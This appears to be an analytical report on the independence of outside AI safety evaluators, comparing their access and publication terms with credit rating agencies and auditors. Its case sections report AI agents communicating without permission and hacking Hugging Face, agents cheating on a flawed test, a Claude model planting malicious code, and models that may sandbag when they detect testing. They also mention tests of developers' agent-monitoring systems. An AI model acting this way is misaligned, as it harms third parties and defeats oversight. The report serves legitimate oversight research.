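Critics replied that Altman had promised more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read staff messages on Slack. Apollo may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches, Apollo must first inform OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Mowshowitz adds that none of the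 four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

OpenAI answered that no standard for embedded assessment exists yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The point about standards is weak, because Anthropic had given METR access close to an employee's a month earlier. OpenAI also conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

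Still, these terms go well beyond the tests in the summer survey. Apollo can see records of what OpenAI rewarded during training, which questioning a finished model would not reveal. However, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may hold back material for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because it is unflattering. An assessor bound by these terms can answer the question it was given, but may not be able to pursue a more worrying one it comes across.

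### Publication

In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early evaluations for Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements with commitments on access.

OpenAI's contract excerpts show the terms of a formal arrangement in 2025. The evaluator, referred to as a "supplier", may use its work for noncommercial research but must submit anything it wants to publish for OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the terms of the contract and anything the evaluator produces with a model that is still unreleased on the planned publication date. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets.

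Under these terms, an evaluator that finds something alarming in an unreleased model cannot tell the public unless OpenAI agrees. OpenAI points out that evaluators can freely publish tests they run independently on the released model. This protects evaluators only partly, because the released model has its safeguards switched on. An evaluator that used the helpful-only version to measure how much a model knows about viruses could not easily repeat the measurement on a version that refuses to answer.

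OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in both 2025 and 2026 that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. It first shares its summaries with the evaluators so they can check the facts. Google DeepMind also has the final say over its equivalent documents. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only publication arrangement it reported was a company-written summary. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, its own experts rated how harmful the evaluators' results were and wrote the reports. Anthropic reported that evaluators could publish after it reviewed their work. None of the three said it had committed in advance to publish an independent report uncut.

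METR obtained better terms in 2026 for a report on the risk of AI agents causing harm inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see unpublished evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report.

Embedded evaluators see far more than other outside evaluators, so both sides have more at stake. Amodei said in September that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas to prevent this included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone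 embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A bar on whole organizations instead of individuals would make each evaluation organization more dependent on a single developer.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could reveal whether OpenAI had made major redactions. More than 200 researchers had signed a public letter demanding independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

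Anthropic's tiers, announced on 15 October, follow the distinction it had drawn between familiar and new evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second and third do not, Reuters reported, but Anthropic can make narrowly defined redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public without revealing what was removed. Anthropic decides when an evaluator has earned the freedom to publish without approval. SecureBio therefore has a reason to be agreeable during its first review, even if Anthropic never asks it to be. The newest evaluators, whose judgment outsiders know least about, also have the least freedom to publish.

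Under Apollo's more detailed agreement with OpenAI, Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the missing information affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

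The arrangement is weakest when an unfavorable finding rests on confidential evidence. Suppose OpenAI had accidentally rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. The proof would be in the training records, which are among the company's most valuable secrets, so OpenAI could legitimately redact it. Readers would then have to take Apollo's conclusion on trust. The right to describe a redaction still makes this much better than silence, because readers would know that evidence existed.

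The other assessors have less to publish. Transluce cannot share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work goes on.

### What the companies' accounts leave out

Developers have a reason to describe their terms favorably, since the Future of Life Institute uses their survey answers to grade them. The answers can also be imprecise. In mid-2025 the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, ticked the box stating that it had commissioned outside testing, but then explained that it intended to share its model with organizations it preferred not to name.

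The most useful missing figure is the share of each evaluator's income that comes from each developer. The survey asked about types of dependency but not about amounts. The amounts matter because, as Coffee argued when comparing corporate bonds with mortgage securities, an assessor gives in to clients more easily when a few of them supply much of its business. An evaluator that earns 40 percent of its income from OpenAI would risk far more in a dispute with the company than one that earns 2 percent, but the contract excerpts would not show the difference.

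Written terms also reveal little about how evaluators restrain themselves. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research acknowledged that, when they wrote about the Hugging Face incident, they weighed the risk that developers would stop inviting outsiders in. Outsiders also cannot see which evaluations ended early or which evaluators refused the terms.

The table sets out the main arrangements as of late November 2026.

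| Evaluator and developer | Choice | Payment | Scope and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invited it | No fee; free model use | Six staff with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic invited it | Unknown | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
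| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic invited it | Unknown | Model tests and attempts to break safeguards; details unsettled in October | Unsettled in October |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI invited it | OpenAI does not list it as free of financial ties | Six staff for four months; four claims about subversion; approved employees only | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence, and Apollo can describe the effect |
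| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI invited it | No fee; free model use | One large training run; a second project not yet settled | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI invited it | OpenAI offers pay to all assessors; acceptance unknown | Six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI invited it, after considering buying it | OpenAI offers pay to all assessors; acceptance unknown | Monitoring and debugging training runs from inside the model | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |
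| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI at OpenAI | Government bodies working with OpenAI by agreement | No financial ties, apart from free model use | Tests of unreleased models, mainly for hacking and weapons risks | Some findings stay private at the institutes' own preference |

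## Case reports: what outside AI evaluators have found and been able to publish

Developers invite evaluators on terms that leave plenty of room for pressure, but there is little evidence on whether evaluators have given in to it. That evidence consists of a few dozen published assessments, most of them by METR, and some disputes over access and money. METR's conclusions have often been unwelcome to the developer. The more worrying signs are the limits developers place on what evaluators can study and publish.

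### Reviews that criticized the developer

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

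METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had looked for full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before replacing the researchers.

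METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. A letter grade can't convey that an evaluator agrees with a conclusion but finds the argument for it poor.

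Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR reviewed those too. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found the conclusion inadequately supported. METR published both versions, so anyone can check that discussion with the developer did not soften the verdict.

In March, METR had also published reviews of two successive drafts of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or its developer (METR, 2026). METR had agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low for two earlier models in its first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This agreement is weak evidence of leniency, because Anthropic may have been right.

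Anthropic's second risk report came out in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and kept its rating for automated research at "low". METR reviewed the section on misaligned models in October. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

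As in May, the evaluator faulted the reasoning but accepted the conclusion. A suspicious reader might object that an evaluator who always does this is giving the developer what it most needs. But these models had not caused a catastrophe, and a strict reviewer might well have accepted the conclusion too.

The November review was less favorable to Anthropic. METR compared the public version of the August report with a private version and other internal data. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR published a second report the same day, after about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and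 October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought this meant Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for that policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

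Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors would be glad to hear that its models were improving twice as fast, so it is hard to say how much this finding hurt the company. The charge that its public report had understated the pace is better evidence of METR's independence, because a company about to go public has good reason to avoid a reputation for incomplete disclosure.

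Readers cannot check the estimate, however. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could describe its access, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. It told readers that they had to rely on its judgment more than it thought ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up. His argument seems reasonable, but the redactions mean that the report's most important claim rests on METR's reputation, as an AAA grade rested on the rating agency's.

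METR has also published unwelcome findings about security. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in which its staff spent three weeks testing the systems a developer uses to monitor its own AI agents. One was at Anthropic in March, and the other, done with a Redwood Research employee, was at OpenAI in October. In both, the testers found weaknesses that they described as novel.

METR takes no fee from any of these companies, so its record is not evidence of how a paid evaluator behaves. It is better evidence of the other pressure on evaluators, the developer's power to decide which evaluators get access.

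### The report on the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

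But OpenAI had a large say in what the three could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside analysis covered only 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records the investigators read dated from the later week. Their agreement listed seven questions and excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's own investigation was adequate.

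Six of the seven questions resembled ones that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior. The investigators found that it had. They reported that perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the test's target programs were impossible to exploit in the way the instructions required, which drove the agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was fair and the answer was useful, but the answer placed part of the blame on a flawed test. The question about training, which might have placed more of the blame on OpenAI, remained out of scope.

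The three investigators did challenge the evidence they were given. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts of agents at work. To check whether this was enough, the investigators took fifteen messages about the attack, looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them, and found three. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. They estimated that the final collection covered a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity. All three credit rating agencies rated mortgage pools without checking the loans, so they would not have found such a gap.

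OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text said otherwise.

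The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that worry about discouraging future invitations had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting, but they stood by their substantive claims. They used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models in the analysis.

This is the clearest admission on record, from the evaluators themselves, that concern for a developer's goodwill affected an AI assessment. S&P's analysts also worried about losing the next deal, but investors learned of it only when the Senate subpoenaed the analysts' email. Because these evaluators disclosed the influence, readers can discount the report, but they can't tell by how much because nobody outside has the earlier drafts.

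METR had made a similar admission in May 2026 in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. A careful editor would presumably cut flattering claims of the same quality too. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

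### Dismissals at OpenAI and a test that Anthropic declined

Evaluators who work inside a company learn a lot from its staff. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reported that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. The three accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

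Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher who briefs an outside evaluator on internal problems will almost certainly handle sensitive information. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* counts the firings among the signs of a deeper cultural problem at OpenAI, but outsiders who haven't seen the underlying messages can't tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. Whatever the company's motive was, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute over contact with METR will probably be more careful about what they tell it. In their letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

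Anthropic's dispute with the UK AI Security Institute looks more like a bank dropping its strictest agency. In the summer of 2026, the institute reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of its 122 cybersecurity test runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to plant malicious code in a real software project. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 weeks later without letting the institute test it first.

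The timing looks suspicious, but there are innocent explanations. The institute had run its tests with internet access on and the developer's cyber safeguards off, and Anthropic had since paused some outside cybersecurity tests to tighten containment. Anthropic was also restricting Mythos 5.1 to selected American organizations, but this is a weaker explanation because a similar restriction on Mythos 5 had not kept the institute out.

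The relationship continued, and in October the institute published a further study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which replayed the scenario and found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But the institute had lost the chance to test before release, when a bad result can still change the safeguards. A bank that dropped a rating agency still had to find another one willing to give the grade, whereas Anthropic needed no replacement because nothing obliged it to obtain the institute's opinion.

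### Private trials on a public leaderboard

The closest thing to a measurement of rating shopping in AI concerns a popularity ranking, not a safety test. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors asked two anonymous models a question and voted for the better answer. The votes produced a public score for each model, which developers liked to advertise.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Chatbot Arena let a few large developers test many variants of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. The paper also found that some developers received far more data from the site than others, which could help them tune their models to its voters' preferences.

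The arithmetic is the same as for a bank that consults three honest agencies and hires the most generous. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error, the highest score will be about two standard deviations too high on average. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the advertised score would overstate the model by about 20. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model and they scored about 17 points apart, showing that the errors were large enough to matter.

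Some of the gain from private testing is real, because variants differ in quality and a developer ought to release the best. The site's operators argued that any developer could test privately and that the practice helped users get better models. Several of the paper's contributors worked at Cohere, whose own models competed in the ranking, but picking the highest of several scores tends to overstate a model's quality regardless of who points it out.

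LMArena's operators revised their rules after it emerged that the version of Llama 4 Meta had entered was not the one it had released to the public. The site has also become a company, and since September 2025 it has sold evaluations to AI developers. It now earns money from some of the firms whose models it ranks, much as the rating agencies began to earn money from the issuers they rated in 1970.

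Developers have less reason to shop for favorable safety evaluations, because no safety score has nearly the commercial value of first place on that leaderboard. That could change if a law or a large customer began to require a passing grade.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI assembled to test models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the work. During the dispute that followed in January 2025, the public learned that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch acknowledged that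 it should have insisted on the right to disclose the funding earlier.

No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the problems. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch published a score of about 10 percent from its own test. OpenAI's higher score had come from a different version of the model that used more computing power, so the two results do not contradict each other. Epoch still published a number that made its funder's announcement look generous. OpenAI's funding had compromised what Epoch disclosed, but there is no sign that it changed how Epoch graded the answers.

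### Why nobody has measured leniency

Economists could show bias in credit ratings because they had thousands of bonds, a common grading scale and a record of which bonds defaulted. AI assessments have no equivalent of any of these.

Few cases are available for testing whether partnering with developers makes evaluators more lenient. A list on METR's website contains 22 assessments published between March 2023 and September 2026, 19 done in partnership with a developer and three with no company involvement. If evaluators in partnerships approved 90 percent of models and impartial ones would approve 70 percent, a study would need about 60 assessments of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The three independent assessments also all concern models from Chinese developers, so any gap might reflect the developers rather than the partnership.

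Outside AI evaluations also lack a common grade. METR has faulted the evidence for one claim, accepted another claim and estimated a rate of acceleration, and these findings can't be placed on a single scale. METR's time horizon is a partial exception because METR reports it for many models, but it measures ability, not safety. Researchers would also need a second evaluator with the same access to compare it with, as economists compared Moody's and S&P ratings of the same bonds, and usually only one outside organization has seen the evidence.

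Economists can check credit ratings against the number of bonds that later default. But events almost never contradict an assessment that puts the risk of a catastrophe at "very low", even if the true risk was ten times higher, because a 1 percent risk and a 0.1 percent risk will both usually be followed by nothing. Smaller incidents could be used instead, but they are hard to match to an earlier assessment. METR published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but only about 5 percent of the agents involved ran on that model. Nearly all the rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and testing the public model could not have predicted what the internal one would do.

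The last obstacle is that some reports are never published. A rating agency's files at least recorded the deals it had lost, and the Senate could demand those files. In METR's joint assessment of early 2026, each company could withdraw before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have announced the withdrawal. Four companies took part to the end, but the published report would look the same if a fifth had joined, disliked what METR found and left.

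## Point-by-point comparison of rating agencies and AI evaluators

Nobody has measured whether developers' power over their evaluators makes AI assessments lenient, so people who expect leniency point to other industries, especially credit ratings. In 2026 the comparison came mostly from critics of a plan for governments to license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to compete for the business of certifying AI developers.

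### What critics infer from the ratings crisis

The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects IVOs to apply the government's minimum rules and then compete on speed and cost, because a stricter IVO would lose clients. His main evidence is the rating agencies. The government had recognized them, as it would license IVOs, and a bank that disliked one agency's view could go to a more compliant rival. An agency that refused to give in to banks would have lost market share at once. The penalties for giving in came about a decade later and never threatened the firms' survival.

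The record supports Scholl on penalties, since S&P and Moody's settled with the Justice Department in 2015 and 2017 and still dominate the market. His account of banks moving on to a softer agency is less accurate. Most mortgage deals had two or three ratings, and the data are more consistent with agencies loosening their standards to keep clients than with banks shopping among honest agencies. This makes the outcome he predicts harder to prevent, because requiring a second IVO would not help if all of them had loosened their standards.

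In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Weil (2026) puts more weight on repeat business. An IVO that hopes for another contract has a reason to grade leniently, and a developer that shops around will find a lenient one. Supporters of the plan answer that the government could revoke a lenient IVO's license. Weil replies that officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the IVO's technical judgment, and if they had it, there would be much less reason to hire IVOs. He would rather have insurers do the checking, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk.

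Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) repeat the parallel in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, but they take it from Scholl, so their support adds no evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also warn that auditors competing for developers' contracts may become rubber stamps, but their precedent is financial auditing.

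Scholl and Weil predict how licensed firms would behave if they earned fees and competed for clients. Few of today's AI evaluators fit that description, so we have to compare them with rating agencies feature by feature.

### Testing a model and reviewing a developer's case

How well the comparison fits depends on what the evaluator does. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes producing facts from judging evidence. An evaluator produces facts when it tries to get a model to help with a weapon or tests a developer's monitoring system by attacking it. It judges evidence when it assesses whether the argument in a developer's risk report is sound, as METR did with Anthropic's.

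The rating agencies judged evidence that others supplied and gathered almost none themselves. S&P ran the bank's loan file through its model and did not check whether the borrowers lived in the houses. An evaluator that runs its own tests on an AI model is less exposed to false information, because a developer can't fill in the model's answers the way a lender could fill in a false income. However, the developer can still decide which version of the model the evaluator sees.

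METR's reviews are closer to ratings. Its assessment of Anthropic's February risk report worked from a survey that Anthropic had designed and run. Shlegeris expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the facts that matter even when AI is at its most dangerous, which would leave reviewers relying on the companies for the rest. He also describes "evidence-laundering" (he doesn't mean the term as an accusation), in which an assessor sees private evidence and publishes a conclusion that rests on facts missing from its report. An AAA grade that drew on an issuer's confidential information worked this way, and so did METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was speeding up.

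Catching a deceptive client would also be harder for AI evaluators than for rating agencies. A rating agency could have caught much of the deception about mortgages by checking a sample of loan files. For AI, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the paper says the technical means for that do not exist yet.

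### Features that carry over

Developers choose their evaluators, as banks chose their agencies, but this is common in other industries. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared 13 American audit systems, ten of which used third-party auditors. In six of the ten, including those for children's products, organic food and company accounts, the audited business picks and pays its auditor. All six require auditors to be accredited, which AI evaluators so far are not. Accreditation is not a complete safeguard, though, since the SEC had recognized all three big rating agencies.

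Raji and colleagues conclude that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company auditing itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has to do little about the result. They give an example from before the current wave of AI testing, in which HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit of its product, controlled the scope, and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is much better, because Apollo will publish its own reports and list the questions it could not assess.

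The research they review also supports Weil's point about repeat business. Car owners tend to stop using emissions-testing stations that fail their cars, and stations with more chances to sell other services pass more cars that should fail. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. But repeat visits also build expertise, and METR's long relationship with Anthropic probably helped it find gaps in the company's reports.

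A few developers commission most AI testing, just as a few underwriters dominated mortgage securities. If an evaluator divides its work equally among four developers and one withdraws, it loses a quarter of its work. No corporate bond issuer accounted for nearly that large a share of a rating agency's business.

AI models are also at least as hard to judge as CDOs, and the field has no agreed standard for judging them. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence says she always works with the client to define what a good result is. The Midas Project complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that AI companies write their own safety frameworks and check their own compliance. Rating agencies at least wrote their own criteria, though fear of losing deals influenced them.

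Penalties for AI evaluators' mistakes are likely to be slow. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews the argument that reputation keeps auditors and rating agencies honest. That argument fails if outsiders can't see the assessor's mistakes, or if one client's fees matter more to the assessor than its reputation with everyone else. Both conditions are plausible in AI. Bondholders know when a bond defaults, but an AI failure inside a company can stay hidden. In August, Fortune (2026) discussed two incidents that nobody noticed at the time, one in which AI models stole data and another in which they planted malware.

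### Features that do not carry over, or not yet

Moody's and S&P were profitable companies protecting a market share above 90 percent. Brundage and colleagues describe the private AI evaluators as mostly nonprofits, and estimate that only a few hundred people, including staff at government institutes, work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced models. In January 2026 they put Apollo Research at about 15 to 20 staff and METR at 21 to 50. Scholl's argument requires an assessor that loses money when it is strict, and METR takes no fee. Developers say that even paid evaluators' fees do not depend on the result, unlike those of the agencies Lashinsky described.

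AI testing also has no equivalent of a AAA rating for a developer to shop for. Shlegeris describes METR's joint assessment as deliberately very hard to use for comparing companies. This makes it less useful to the public but gives a developer no score to advertise.

Few laws yet reward AI developers for a favorable evaluation. Langenbucher points out that a gatekeeper's refusal to cooperate can stop misconduct only if the client needs its approval. Banks needed the rating agencies' approval, while developers rarely need an evaluator's. Developers therefore have less reason to press evaluators for a good result, and evaluators have less power to stop a release. Some laws are starting to change this. Connecticut has approved a pilot in which an IVO's certificate would help a developer in court, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028.

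### Features that may be worse for AI

The agencies had loan records, though few covered a national fall in house prices. Evaluators have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk of one. If developers released 100 powerful models and none caused a catastrophe, that would barely rule out a 3 percent risk per release, because with that risk there would still be about a 5 percent chance of no catastrophe. Showing with the same confidence that the risk was below 1 in 1,000, roughly the five-year default rate of AAA corporate bonds, would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe.

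A developer can also withhold access. A rating agency that lost a client could still publish an unsolicited rating from public information, but an evaluator cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats.

Under the earlier theory of when an agency lies, access to a developer can tempt an evaluator in the same way a fee tempts an agency. Suppose that access to one developer is worth $5 million to an evaluator in research and donations, and that a harsh report lowers its chance of being invited back by 20 percentage points. Softening the report is then worth $1 million, the same as the agency's fee in the earlier example. In a boom, when 5 percent of bad bonds defaulted, lying cost that agency $450,000 on average. If the evaluator's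 reputation is worth the same and the disaster it is assessing has a 0.1 percent chance of happening, softening the report costs it only $9,000 on average. This calculation leaves out the evaluator's conscience and any donors who fund it because it is independent, and METR's published criticisms suggest that these matter a lot.

Scholl and Weil both stress who gets hurt. Someone buying a building wants strict fire codes because a fire could injure them. A company that buys an AI agent has less reason to care if the agent attacks somebody else's computers. Bondholders had their own money at stake, but they could not be relied on to demand accurate ratings either, because some wanted a high rating only to satisfy a rule. The crisis also hurt people who had never owned a mortgage bond.

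An AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better or deliberately underperform, which a mortgage bond could not do. The closest parallel in credit ratings was banks using S&P's own software to design CDOs that would pass. An agency could in principle have hidden its software from the banks, but an evaluator has to show the model the test to run it.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing systems and scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on factors such as uncertainty about the risk, possible harm to outsiders and the cost of checking claims. Credit ratings averaged 1.5, aviation 2.43 and cybersecurity at nuclear plants 2.66. Advanced AI got a range of 1.7 to 2.86. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves in high-scoring industries. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies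 take part directly in the most safety-critical AI tests, though they did not measure whether any of the nine systems worked.

Some of the scores are doubtful. The harm that credit ratings could do to outsiders is scored as low, which is hard to accept after 2008. That score was based on a British register of national risks in which the nearest entry was a technology failure at a large bank. Raising it to high would lift the average for credit ratings to about 1.8, still near the bottom of the range for AI.

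### Is Arthur Andersen a closer precedent?

Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, calls financial auditing "perhaps the closest analogy". Financial auditors check a company's published accounts, and the company usually picks and pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron and feared losing a lucrative client. Raji and colleagues report that Enron's accounts overstated its profits by $1.5 billion.

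METR's work at Anthropic closely resembles a financial audit in several respects. METR's staff work inside the company, read its internal records and give an opinion on a report that the company wrote. An auditor's fee doesn't depend on a favorable opinion, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind say the same about what they pay evaluators.

Evaluators that also provide services to developers risk the conflict of interest Andersen had when it consulted for companies it audited. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) agreed that one organization should not both support a model's developer and audit the model. OpenAI counts Goodfire among its assessors, and Goodfire will also help monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. METR has no such contract with a developer, so its dependence on developers for access to models is a different problem from Andersen's.

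Andersen lost its clients after Enron, while the big rating agencies kept theirs. A damaged reputation can therefore destroy an auditor, but that threat did not prevent the fraud. Scholl says governments have since avoided policies that might put another large accounting firm out of business. He notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

Fathom acknowledges that auditors examine a fixed set of books, while AI systems keep changing. Auditors also have shared accounting rules to apply. The larger difference is that auditors mostly check what has already happened, while rating agencies estimate the chance of a future loss. An evaluator that calls a catastrophic risk "very low" is making a judgment like a rating agency's. METR's methods resemble an auditor's, but the question it answers is closer to the one behind an AAA rating.

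Safeguards from auditing can still improve the parts of an assessment that someone can check. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found better audits from auditors whom the American accounting watchdog created after Enron could inspect than from those it could not, who mostly audited foreign companies. An inspector could check whether an AI evaluator saw the right records, but could not confirm that a risk estimated at 0.1 percent was really 0.1 percent.

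The table rates how far AI testing shared each feature of the pre-2008 ratings business in early December 2026.

| Feature of the ratings business | Match in AI testing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The client chooses its assessor | Strong | Developers invite evaluators and can stop inviting them |
| A few clients dominate | Strong | A handful of companies build the most capable models |
| The assessor relies on the client's data | Partial | Reviewers rely on it heavily; testers produce their own results, on a version the developer supplies |
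| The product is hard to judge | Strong | Evaluators have no agreed standard and often define success with the client |
| Penalties for leniency are slow or weak | Strong | Outsiders may never learn of a failure, and a rare risk seldom proves an assessor wrong |
| The client pays | Partial | OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, but METR and the government institutes take no fee |
| The fee depends on a favorable result | Absent | OpenAI and Google DeepMind say their payments do not depend on findings |
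| The assessor is a profitable company defending its market share | Absent | Most private evaluators are small nonprofits |
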